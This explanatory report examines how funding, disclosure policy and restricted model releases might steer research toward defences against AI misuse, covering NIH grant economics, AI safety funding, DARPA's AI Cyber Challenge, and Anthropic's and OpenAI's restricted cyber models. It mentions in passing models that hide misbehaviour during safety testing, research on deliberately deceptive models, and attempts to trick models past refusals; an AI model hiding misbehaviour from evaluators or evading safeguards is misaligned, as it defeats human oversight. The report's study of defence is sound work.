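The argument is strongest against relying on defence alone to prevent extinction, where one failure could be enough, and weaker against defensive investment in general. Partial defences still help against fraud and most other crime. A detector that stops half of voice scams, for example, is worth having even if nothing stops the rest. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, and suggest that strong controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies could make it more viable, though these would require much more government involvement.

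Buterin's essay is more optimistic about biology. It imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters slow the disease everywhere, portable testers are adapted within a day or so to detect the new virus, and about 60 per cent of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home. Together these measures stop an outbreak that might have been five times worse than Covid. Filters have the important advantage of working against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. But the scenario is fiction, and it assumes that governments and building owners installed the equipment years earlier. Whether Barnett and Scher are right about biology depends heavily on whether broad defences like these can stop a pathogen designed to evade them.

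Nielsen raises a harder case, "recipes for ruin", which are technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. He does not claim that any exist, but he thinks that if they do, ignorance is probably the only sensible protection, because no defence could be ready everywhere. In the exposure model, $G$ would then have no finite value, and investing in the defence would not shorten the exposure period. A research programme looking for a defence could still do harm, because it might discover the recipe.

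## Can funders and research communities change the direction of AI research?

Differential investment depends on funding to draw researchers into protective work. But researchers' training, equipment and reputations tie them to their current subjects, and many of the best-equipped AI researchers work for companies that set their own research priorities. The most careful evidence on what it takes to redirect research comes from medicine and energy.

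### What a change of subject costs

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists choose the subject of many NIH grants, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) explains how he used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

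Myers combined data on the amount of money in each funding call, how similar its subject was to each scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists ignore calls that are far from their own work unless the sum is large, their applications show how much money makes up for how much distance. Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing their research by 30 per cent, a size of change that is common in his data. None of the NIH's usual types of grant pays that much.

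According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The two estimates use different scales, so neither confirms the other's exact figure, but both are high.

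Similarity also influenced scientists far more than budget size did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets attracted only slightly more applicants.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed the winners' research. Better scientists win more often, so he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single round of grants probably can't create a permanent field of voice-clone detection.

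The $4 million pays for research as well as for the change of subject. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that more productive scientists seemed to pursue targeted calls, which may more than offset the additional cost.

A funder can reduce the cost by recruiting students who have not yet specialised, or people already close to the subject, such as audio researchers for work on cloned voices. It could also pay for scientists to change their laboratory's focus, but Myers knew of no grant with that purpose. Funders almost always expected papers, which a researcher learning a new subject is slow to produce.

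These figures may not carry over to AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, instruments and staff, whereas an engineer can move from generating speech to detecting it with much the same software and chips, which should make AI researchers cheaper to redirect. But AI researchers can often take company jobs that pay far more than a university, so a grant has to compete with salaries that few biologists could expect.

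### Why research follows markets and existing knowledge

Myers measured individual scientists' reluctance to move. Economists who study directed technical change look at whole economies and ask why inventors improve some technologies and neglect others. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean and a dirty way of producing the same sort of thing, such as electricity from sunlight and from coal. In the model, each researcher chooses the sector where an invention is likely to earn more.

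Let $\Pi_c$ and $\Pi_d$ be the profit a researcher can expect from clean and dirty research. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d} \times \left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \times \frac{L_c}{L_d} \times \frac{A_c}{A_d}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the chance that a research project succeeds, $p$ the price of the sector's output, $L$ the number of workers who use its machines, $A$ the quality of its existing technology, and $\alpha$ the share of machines in production. The last term in the equation reflects the advantage of existing knowledge, because improving a good machine by 5 per cent creates more value than improving a poor one by the same percentage. The term $L_c/L_d$ is the relative size of the market, which matters because an inventor earns more from a machine that many people use.

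Prices push the other way. The backward sector produces less, so its output is scarcer and more expensive, and this attracts research. How strongly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, which measures how readily buyers replace one product with the other. If they hardly care where their electricity comes from, scarcity barely raises the price of the clean kind. Once workers and prices have adjusted, and leaving out a small correction for the size of a single invention, the ratio becomes

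$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} \approx \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and research goes to whichever sector is already ahead. That sector's lead then grows, which makes the other sector even less attractive.

A hypothetical example shows how large a subsidy must be and how long it must last. Suppose $\alpha = 1/3$, $\varepsilon = 3$, clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, and the clean technology is half as good as the dirty one. Clean research then earns $0.5^{4/3}$, or about 40 per cent, of what dirty research earns, so a subsidy must add about 150 per cent to clean profits to attract researchers. If those researchers improve clean technology by 5 per cent a year while dirty technology stands still, the clean sector catches up in about 14 years. After that, clean research is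 more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

Delay is expensive in this model. If the government waits five years while dirty technology improves by 5 per cent a year, the subsidy has to start at about 250 per cent and last about 19 years.

A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the environment starts in good enough condition and the two products are strong substitutes, which Acemoglu and colleagues define as $\varepsilon \geq 1/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.5 in this example. When $\varepsilon$ is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still moves all research to the clean sector, but use of the dirty product keeps growing with the economy, so the government has to intervene permanently. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the products are complements, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

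Many defences against misuse are not substitutes for the technology being misused. With enough investment, generators limited to ready-made voices might permanently replace voice cloners in the audiobook market, but nobody buys a detector of cloned voices instead of a voice cloner. Demand for detectors comes from the spread of cloning, so a subsidy for detection would not draw research away from cloning, however long it lasted. More hopefully, better cloning enlarges the market for detection, which should attract private research if the people who benefit from detectors are willing to pay for them.

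Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a carbon tax to reduce present pollution and a research subsidy to influence what people invent. A tax alone could do both, but only if it were high enough to distort the economy more than necessary. The equivalent for AI misuse would be to penalise or restrict harmful use directly and reserve the research budget for building defences.

The model assumes that clean research builds only on clean knowledge. Donald (2023) allowed knowledge to pass between technologies, and used patents to estimate how much does so in US transport and electricity generation. A carbon price and a subsidy still produced large increases in clean technology, but very slowly. One of the estimated half-lives, the time taken to get halfway to the new long-run position, was 121 years. AI research moves much faster than power engineering, so that number means little for AI. The spillover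 behind it is more relevant, because advances in machine learning often improve both generators and detectors.

### Solar panels and embryos

Solar power shows how large a technology can become when policy redirects investment toward it. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built factories to serve this market and later ones in other countries. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a solar module fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to about $0.38 in 2019. By then, new solar plants in many places could compete without such generous support.

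Germany's guarantee paid for electricity, so officials did not have to choose which research project would succeed. It enlarged the market, and manufacturers had their own reasons to look for improvements. A bank regulator could do something similar by making banks bear the losses from cloned-voice fraud, which would give them a reason to buy whatever protection worked. This would also help with the problem Myers found, because researchers and companies who expect customers for years have more reason to stay in a field than those with a four-year grant.

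However, cheap solar power did not end coal use, and world coal consumption reached a record in 2024. Criminals have even less reason than electricity companies to switch to a safer substitute, because a voice cloner they already have costs almost nothing to use.

The US government's experience with embryo research suggests that a funder that can start a field cannot necessarily stop one by withholding money. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which excluded most work on embryonic stem cells. Two years later a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, with money from the biotechnology company Geron, became the first to grow human embryonic stem cells. In 2001 the government allowed federal support for research on 61 existing cell lines. Sandberg notes that private funding continued and that American states provided money to stop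 scientists moving abroad. California's voters approved $3 billion for this in 2004.

The restriction may well have slowed some work, since state programmes take years to organise and laboratories with federal grants had to keep their equipment separate. But it could not end research that other funders wanted to support. Public funders have even less influence over AI. If every government refused grants for voice cloning, the companies that sell it would barely be affected. Funding a neglected defence can therefore change more than withdrawing money from a popular capability.

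### How much money goes to safety and defence?

Public and philanthropic funders have announced several large programmes for AI safety since 2024. The table lists some of the best known but leaves out funding for cyber defence.

| Funder | Amount | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | May 2024 | Protecting the institutions and services that AI affects |
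| ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do |
| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | $40 million | February 2025 | Technical AI safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | £15 million at launch, later £27 million | July 2025 and February 2026 | Keeping AI systems to their developers' and users' intentions |
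| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no timetable | October 2025 | Curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI |

At about $1.33 to the pound, the first four programmes total roughly $165 million. If redirecting AI researchers cost as much as redirecting the biomedical scientists Myers studied, that would pay for about 40 people to change direction by 30 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could provide much more. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, but this covers medicine and other programmes as well as resilience.

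Little of the $165 million is specifically for preventing misuse. The two largest programmes (ARIA's and Coefficient Giving's) and the Alignment Project mainly fund research on AI systems that do things their developers did not intend. Some of that research also helps against criminals, for instance if it makes a model's refusals harder to remove. The systemic safety grants, the smallest item, come closest to funding the defences that protect a bank's customers.

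By comparison, four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or about $165 million every two hours. This is 77 per cent more than they spent in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports the total in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, citing figures the *Financial Times* compiled after the companies' first-quarter results.

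That comparison is unfair because capital spending and grants pay for different things. Capital spending pays for data centres, chips and networks that will last for years, and much of it serves customers who want to store files or run ordinary software. Very little of it is research. The grants run over several years and pay mainly for people's time and experiments. They also exclude companies' own spending on safety, which may well be more than all the grants combined. The same data centre can be used to train a more dangerous model and to test its safeguards, so its cost can't be assigned wholly to either side. Company and public funding also overlap, because OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project.

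It would be more useful to compare one kind of research with another, for example by the staff and computing time that each company gives to safeguards against misuse and to new capabilities. Companies rarely publish these figures. Until they do, the $725 billion is mainly evidence that funders cannot outspend the industry and should look for work that it will leave undone.

### What companies will fund themselves

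A grant adds little if it funds work a company would have done anyway. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to find out which safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were likely to leave to others. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the best-fitting category.

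The largest group, 31 papers, was about using human feedback to train models. Another 19 were about explaining models' internal workings. The three categories most directly related to misuse were robustness (ten papers), which includes resistance to jailbreaks; tests for dangerous capabilities (nine); and unlearning (two), which removes a model's ability to do dangerous tasks. Together these three made up about a quarter of the total. Some of this work also addresses accidents, however, and research on human feedback also helps train models to refuse harmful requests.

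Delaney and colleagues partly attribute the pattern to three commercial incentives. Safety work can protect a company's reputation, which could suffer if its chatbot insulted customers or helped someone commit a poisoning. It can help the company comply with regulations. It can also make the product more useful. Research on human feedback, the most popular subject, is especially effective at this.

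They expected three subjects to remain neglected because none of these incentives was likely to grow much. The companies had published no qualifying papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting, one on deliberately building small deceptive models to test safety methods, and two on safety by design, the attempt to build systems that come with formal proofs of how they will behave. ARIA's £59 million goes to safety by design, so at least one public funder has put a large sum into a subject on which companies had published little.

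The count is now more than two years old and covers only published papers. Companies may keep safety research to themselves because publishing it would help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies are more likely to withhold some research on robustness than research on models' internal workings. Publication restrictions can therefore make investment harder to direct. A funder who sees few papers on jailbreaks cannot tell whether the subject is neglected or the research is secret, and may pay a university to repeat work that companies have already done.

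Delaney and colleagues also excluded defences outside the model, such as using AI to protect other people's computers. Companies probably have the least incentive to work on these. A developer whose model gives a fraudster a script can expect bad publicity, so it has reason to improve the model's refusals. It gains much less when a bank stops a fraudster by checking identities more carefully, particularly if the fraudster used a competitor's model. A company might still sell such defences or support them through a foundation, but public and philanthropic money is likely to make the most difference where the defences benefit people who are not the developer's customers.

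### Do research agendas change what people study?

Researchers who agree on which problems matter can try to influence the field without controlling much money. In May 2026, Singapore's government brought AI researchers and officials together for the second year to draw up a shared list of research priorities. It appeared in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba as well as universities and government safety institutes.

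The group's 2025 list covered assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. The revised list adds societal resilience, meaning preparation for the misuse and failures that other measures do not prevent. The contributors added this because misuse was growing and prevention alone had proved insufficient. They were particularly concerned about open-weight models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

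Several of the misuse priorities concern those models. One is to retrain a model for harm before releasing it, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Another is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which the agenda describes as the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Others are to develop unlearning methods that withstand attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge, and ways to trace harmful models once they are in circulation. For biology, the agenda recommends studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For cybersecurity, it recommends faster repairs and tools that favour defenders.

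The agenda says that the science of addressing sexual images made without consent and child abuse material is comparatively mature. Companies already know how to filter training data, detect such images and label synthetic ones. The main obstacle is that too few have adopted common standards. The agenda also says that existing methods could have prevented many other AI incidents. A funder who followed this advice would spend some of a research budget on persuading or helping companies to use these methods.

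It is too early to know whether the 2026 agenda has changed anyone's work, and it would be hard to tell even later. People who write research agendas tend to include problems they already study, so papers on those problems could have increased without the agenda. Events also influence the agenda, as the addition of societal resilience shows. A better test would compare subjects that made the agenda with similar ones that narrowly missed it, before and after publication, as Myers did with grant applicants.

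Existing evidence suggests that listing a subject in a research agenda has limited influence on companies by itself. Delaney and colleagues took their categories largely from earlier research agendas and reviews, some from 2016 and 2020. The companies published dozens of papers on the listed subject that made their products more useful, but none on multi-agent safety or on controlling models that might be working against their developers. The agendas may still have influenced students and universities, which the study did not cover, and companies may have worked on the missing subjects privately. But commercial usefulness explains the companies' publications better than inclusion in an agenda does.

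Agendas probably influence research more when they guide funders' spending. The targeted calls Myers studied were in effect short agendas with $2–3 million attached, and they changed what the winners published for a few years. An agenda can also help funders find gaps and give young researchers some assurance that reviewers and employers will value work on an unfashionable subject. That assurance matters because changing subjects puts a researcher's reputation at risk as well as their income.

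### Will automated research help defenders as much as attackers?

Companies increasingly use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results in AI research. This could make redirecting research much cheaper. The scientists Myers studied were expensive to redirect because each had spent years learning one subject, whereas an AI system can switch from speech generation to fraud detection as soon as someone gives it new instructions. Computing time would then be the scarce resource, and funders mostly have to buy it from the companies that own it.

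In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider whether automating AI R&D would speed up protective work as much as other work, and conclude that nobody has the data to say. Automation could favour defence if protective abilities are easier to automate than dangerous ones. They give the example of AI systems that predict when and how someone might attempt a biological or chemical attack, which would give defenders an advantage at any given level of danger.

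Automated AI research could also favour dangerous capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher makes the fastest progress when it can try thousands of ideas and score each one immediately. A programming test provides such a score, but a safety test may not, particularly if the model can hide its misbehaviour during testing.

This argument is less troubling for many defences against misuse than for AI safety in general. A computer can calculate the error rate of a cloned-voice detector in seconds, so automated researchers should be good at improving the detector. But automated researchers could help forgers just as much by testing fakes against it. Defences such as better fraud reporting or clearer advice to customers can't be scored instantly, because researchers have to wait months to see whether people behave differently.

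A second problem, raised by Chan and colleagues, is that institutions may not speed up when research does. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers will gain a capability in 24 months. Defenders need 18 months of research to develop protection and another 12 months to install it, so it is ready after 30 months and the exposure period is 6 months. If automation doubles the speed of research on both sides, attackers gain the capability after 12 months. Defenders finish their research after 9 months but still need 12 to install the result, so protection arrives after 21 months. The exposure period grows from 6 months to 9, although automation sped up both sides' research equally.

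To return to 6 months of exposure, defensive research would have to go three times as fast as before while the attackers' research went only twice as fast. Alternatively, defenders could cut installation from 12 months to 9. Speeding up defensive research could never eliminate the exposure period in this example, because installation alone takes as long as the attackers need. A funder who expects research to accelerate should therefore spend more of its money on procurement, training and staff at the institutions that have to use the defences.

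Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking automation and its effects. Several would show whether protective work is keeping up with capability research. Companies could test AI systems separately on safety research and capability research, and ask staff on both kinds of team how much faster AI makes them. A more demanding method is to assign tasks at random to people with and without AI help and compare the results. Outsiders could use public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing time and how many researchers they employ.

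Staff surveys are the easiest of these to start but among the least reliable, since people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. A funder could use even rough totals. If safety teams gained much less from automation than other teams, the funder could pay for the tests and datasets that automated researchers need before they can work on defence.

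## What has happened in cybersecurity, where both responses have been used?

Computer-security researchers who find a dangerous flaw routinely withhold the details, usually for only a few months, so that someone can repair it. Since 2023 the US government and AI companies have also paid for tools that find and repair flaws automatically. In 2026 two companies went further and restricted their own models, partly to give defenders a lead.

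### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later. The usual deadline has been 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long gave makers 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a patch on day 47, the team would publish the details on day 77. If a maker missed the deadline, the team published without waiting the extra 30 days.

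The deadline gives the maker a reason to act. Without one, a company can leave a flaw in place for years, as Blaze says the lock industry did with master keys. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero said around the start of 2020 that makers had fixes within 90 days for 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported. If no fix follows, the delay leaves users exposed and unaware while attackers look for the same flaw.

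A patch may also take a long time to reach users, particularly when other companies have built the faulty code into their own products. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial meant to shorten this delay (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the affected product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Companies that use the code then know that a fix is coming, while attackers learn little about how to exploit the flaw.

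AI has weakened the assumption that a privately reported flaw will stay private for 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that models can now help write the patch. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. After a patch appears, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

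Project Zero is shortening its deadlines more gradually. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it now publishes a bug's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Users are no longer guaranteed a month to install a patch, so one released on day 89 would give them one day.

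In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins says he expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes some allowance for this by offering a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress and promising to agree on a pace before sending any project a large volume of reports. A short deadline is still dangerous if maintainers cannot meet it, because attackers then get the details of an unrepaired flaw.

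### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used prizes to pay for faster repairs. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), an academic review of the contest, reports that the systems used language models and worked on real open-source projects written in C and Java.

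For the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, and that a patch took 45 minutes on average.

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for these results. In its announcement, the teams found 86 per cent of the flaws and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77 and 61 per cent. The numbers of flaws found and patched are the same in both, but the higher percentages fit a total of 63 flaws and the lower ones a total of 70. The teams patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

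Each successful task cost about $152, but tasks included proving that a flaw exists and assessing reports of flaws, as well as writing patches. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would have cost less, because seven teams were working on the same code.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* notes that the maintainers of one C project had found and patched one of these flaws in parallel.

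The finalists had agreed to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA released four of the seven immediately and promised the others within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA thus invested in defence without restricting publication. Any maintainer can run the tools, but any attacker can also use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them. The contest's prizes, which totalled more than $29 million according to DARPA, therefore funded some capability for attackers as well as defenders.

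DARPA then set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. When this programme ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. One of the tools, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, according to a summary of a post by OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security. The two counts may overlap. OpenSSF has also formed a group to maintain the tools, which matters because software maintainers are unlikely to adopt abandoned tools.

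### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined investment with restriction. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

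Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, so they presumably cost the company less. Participants who use up the credits pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produces.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and is open only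 to organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

Anthropic reported the largest figures for what partners found. After one month it counted more than 10,000 serious flaws, and by October it reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The later figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check most of this while the details remain secret.

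Some individual results are easier to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update in May reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Mosk's study of public disclosures also supports the claim that access helped, but it cannot confirm a total of 129,000.

### How many of the flaws were fixed?

Anthropic publishes fuller figures for its own search of open-source software. The table gives the counts for 2 November 2026 from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

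| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic had reported. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. According to the dashboard, patches may not have been widely installed.

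VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. The dashboard also includes repairs that maintainers released without a public advisory, which may partly explain why its count is higher. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, but most of those had never been reported to a maintainer. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of the flaws that were reported. Even by Anthropic's count, most reported flaws had no known patch.

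VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been much use to attackers, a possibility VulnCheck raises, but the number would also be low if the programme had achieved its purpose of repairing flaws before attackers used them.

The shortage of people to check and repair flaws is clearer than the number of attacks prevented. In May Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down. In October it started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects that sign up findings that no human has reviewed. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received and rated six as low severity, and nine were still waiting. The outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the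 findings they reviewed, so maintainers now appear to do much of the work of sorting good reports from bad ones.

Glasswing's budget does not match this shortage well. Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much for credits to use the model as it donated to open-source groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. Large companies have staff to review the results, but volunteer maintainers often do not. For them, another dollar spent on reviewers would probably prevent more misuse than another dollar spent on searching for flaws.

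### GPT-6 Astra and the outside tests

OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

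OpenAI plans to give more defenders access with fewer refusals through a programme called Daybreak. Anti-Abuse reports that Daybreak had already offered defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model.

This approach gives up fewer benefits than Anthropic's did in April, because the public can use Astra for everything else. But it depends more heavily on the refusals, because anyone with an account can try to trick Astra, while only attackers with access to Mythos Preview could try to trick it.

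The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both companies' claims about their models' abilities using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models completed the hardest one, which has stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

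The newer of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. These figures support OpenAI's decision to treat the abilities as dangerous, but they probably understate how hard it is to attack a real company. The network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, one important Windows protection was switched off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

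AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results indicate what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model of this quality. They don't measure how well OpenAI's refusals block attackers.

### How long does the lead last?

Defenders with early access keep their lead only until attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards. A comparable open-weight model ends the lead, but a rival's closed model may not. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

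If that estimate holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026, counting from the April announcement. Anthropic expected a somewhat longer lead. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, predicted that many other companies would produce comparable models in 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards. AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, so they do not update the estimate for open weights. That estimate is also an average over test tasks, and an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview on common flaws long before it does on the hardest ones.

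Defenders then have to find and report flaws, and write and install patches, within that time. In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average looks too low because it leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The Zero Day Initiative's advisories, which cover many companies' products, show a median of roughly 100 days from report to release.

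Installing patches takes longer still. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took around 55 days after a patch became available to fix half the instances of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the flaws found through Glasswing.

Adding 100 days to 55 gives about five months. So if a researcher had reported a flaw on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, about half of the affected machines might have been safe by early September, within the range AISI's estimate allows. The other half would still have been exposed, and most flaws were reported after the announcement. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software by early November, or about 730 a month since the announcement. At that rate, reporting the remaining candidates would take nearly four years. Many of them will turn out to be minor,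 duplicated or wrong, but the lead is still far too short to work through them all.

An individual flaw may stop being secret even before the lead in models ends. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in November, up from two in September. Some may be flaws that Claude models found twice, but others are probably flaws that someone else reported first, and an attacker could have found those too. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Google had discovered a server holding an attacker's system for finding flaws and turning them into weapons.

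The lead most helps organisations that own their code and can update their users quickly. Mozilla wrote its own repairs for Firefox and could send them to users automatically. Anthropic reported that companies used a less powerful, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, within three weeks. A few months of early access can therefore protect a browser's users quite well, but it does much less for a water company that has to shut down equipment to update it. Anthropic's new deadlines make an exception for critical infrastructure, where a fix may take longer than 45 days.

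### Who counts as a defender?

The most obvious objection to early access is that it leaves out most defenders. The launch partners were nearly all large American companies. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had invited only about 200 organisations. Once attackers have a similar model, they may target the hospitals and small businesses that had no early access.

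Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fix to the Linux kernel protects anyone who installs it, including people outside Glasswing. Mosk's study also suggests some benefit to firms without access.

This answers the objection for shared software, but not for an organisation's own programs or network setup. The AISI range illustrates this, because the models had to find their own way through a particular network with several layers of protection. A supplier's patches can remove some of the weaknesses in such a network, but someone at the organisation still has to test for the rest. Small organisations can do this with the less capable public models or apply to the verification programmes.

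Wider access would also weaken the restriction. Each additional organisation has employees who might misuse the model and accounts that criminals might steal. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, defended the narrow release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). If the software industry needs time to prepare, as Anthropic claims, it makes sense to begin with the organisations that can repair the most widely used code and to admit others as the repairs spread. The June and October expansions roughly follow that order.

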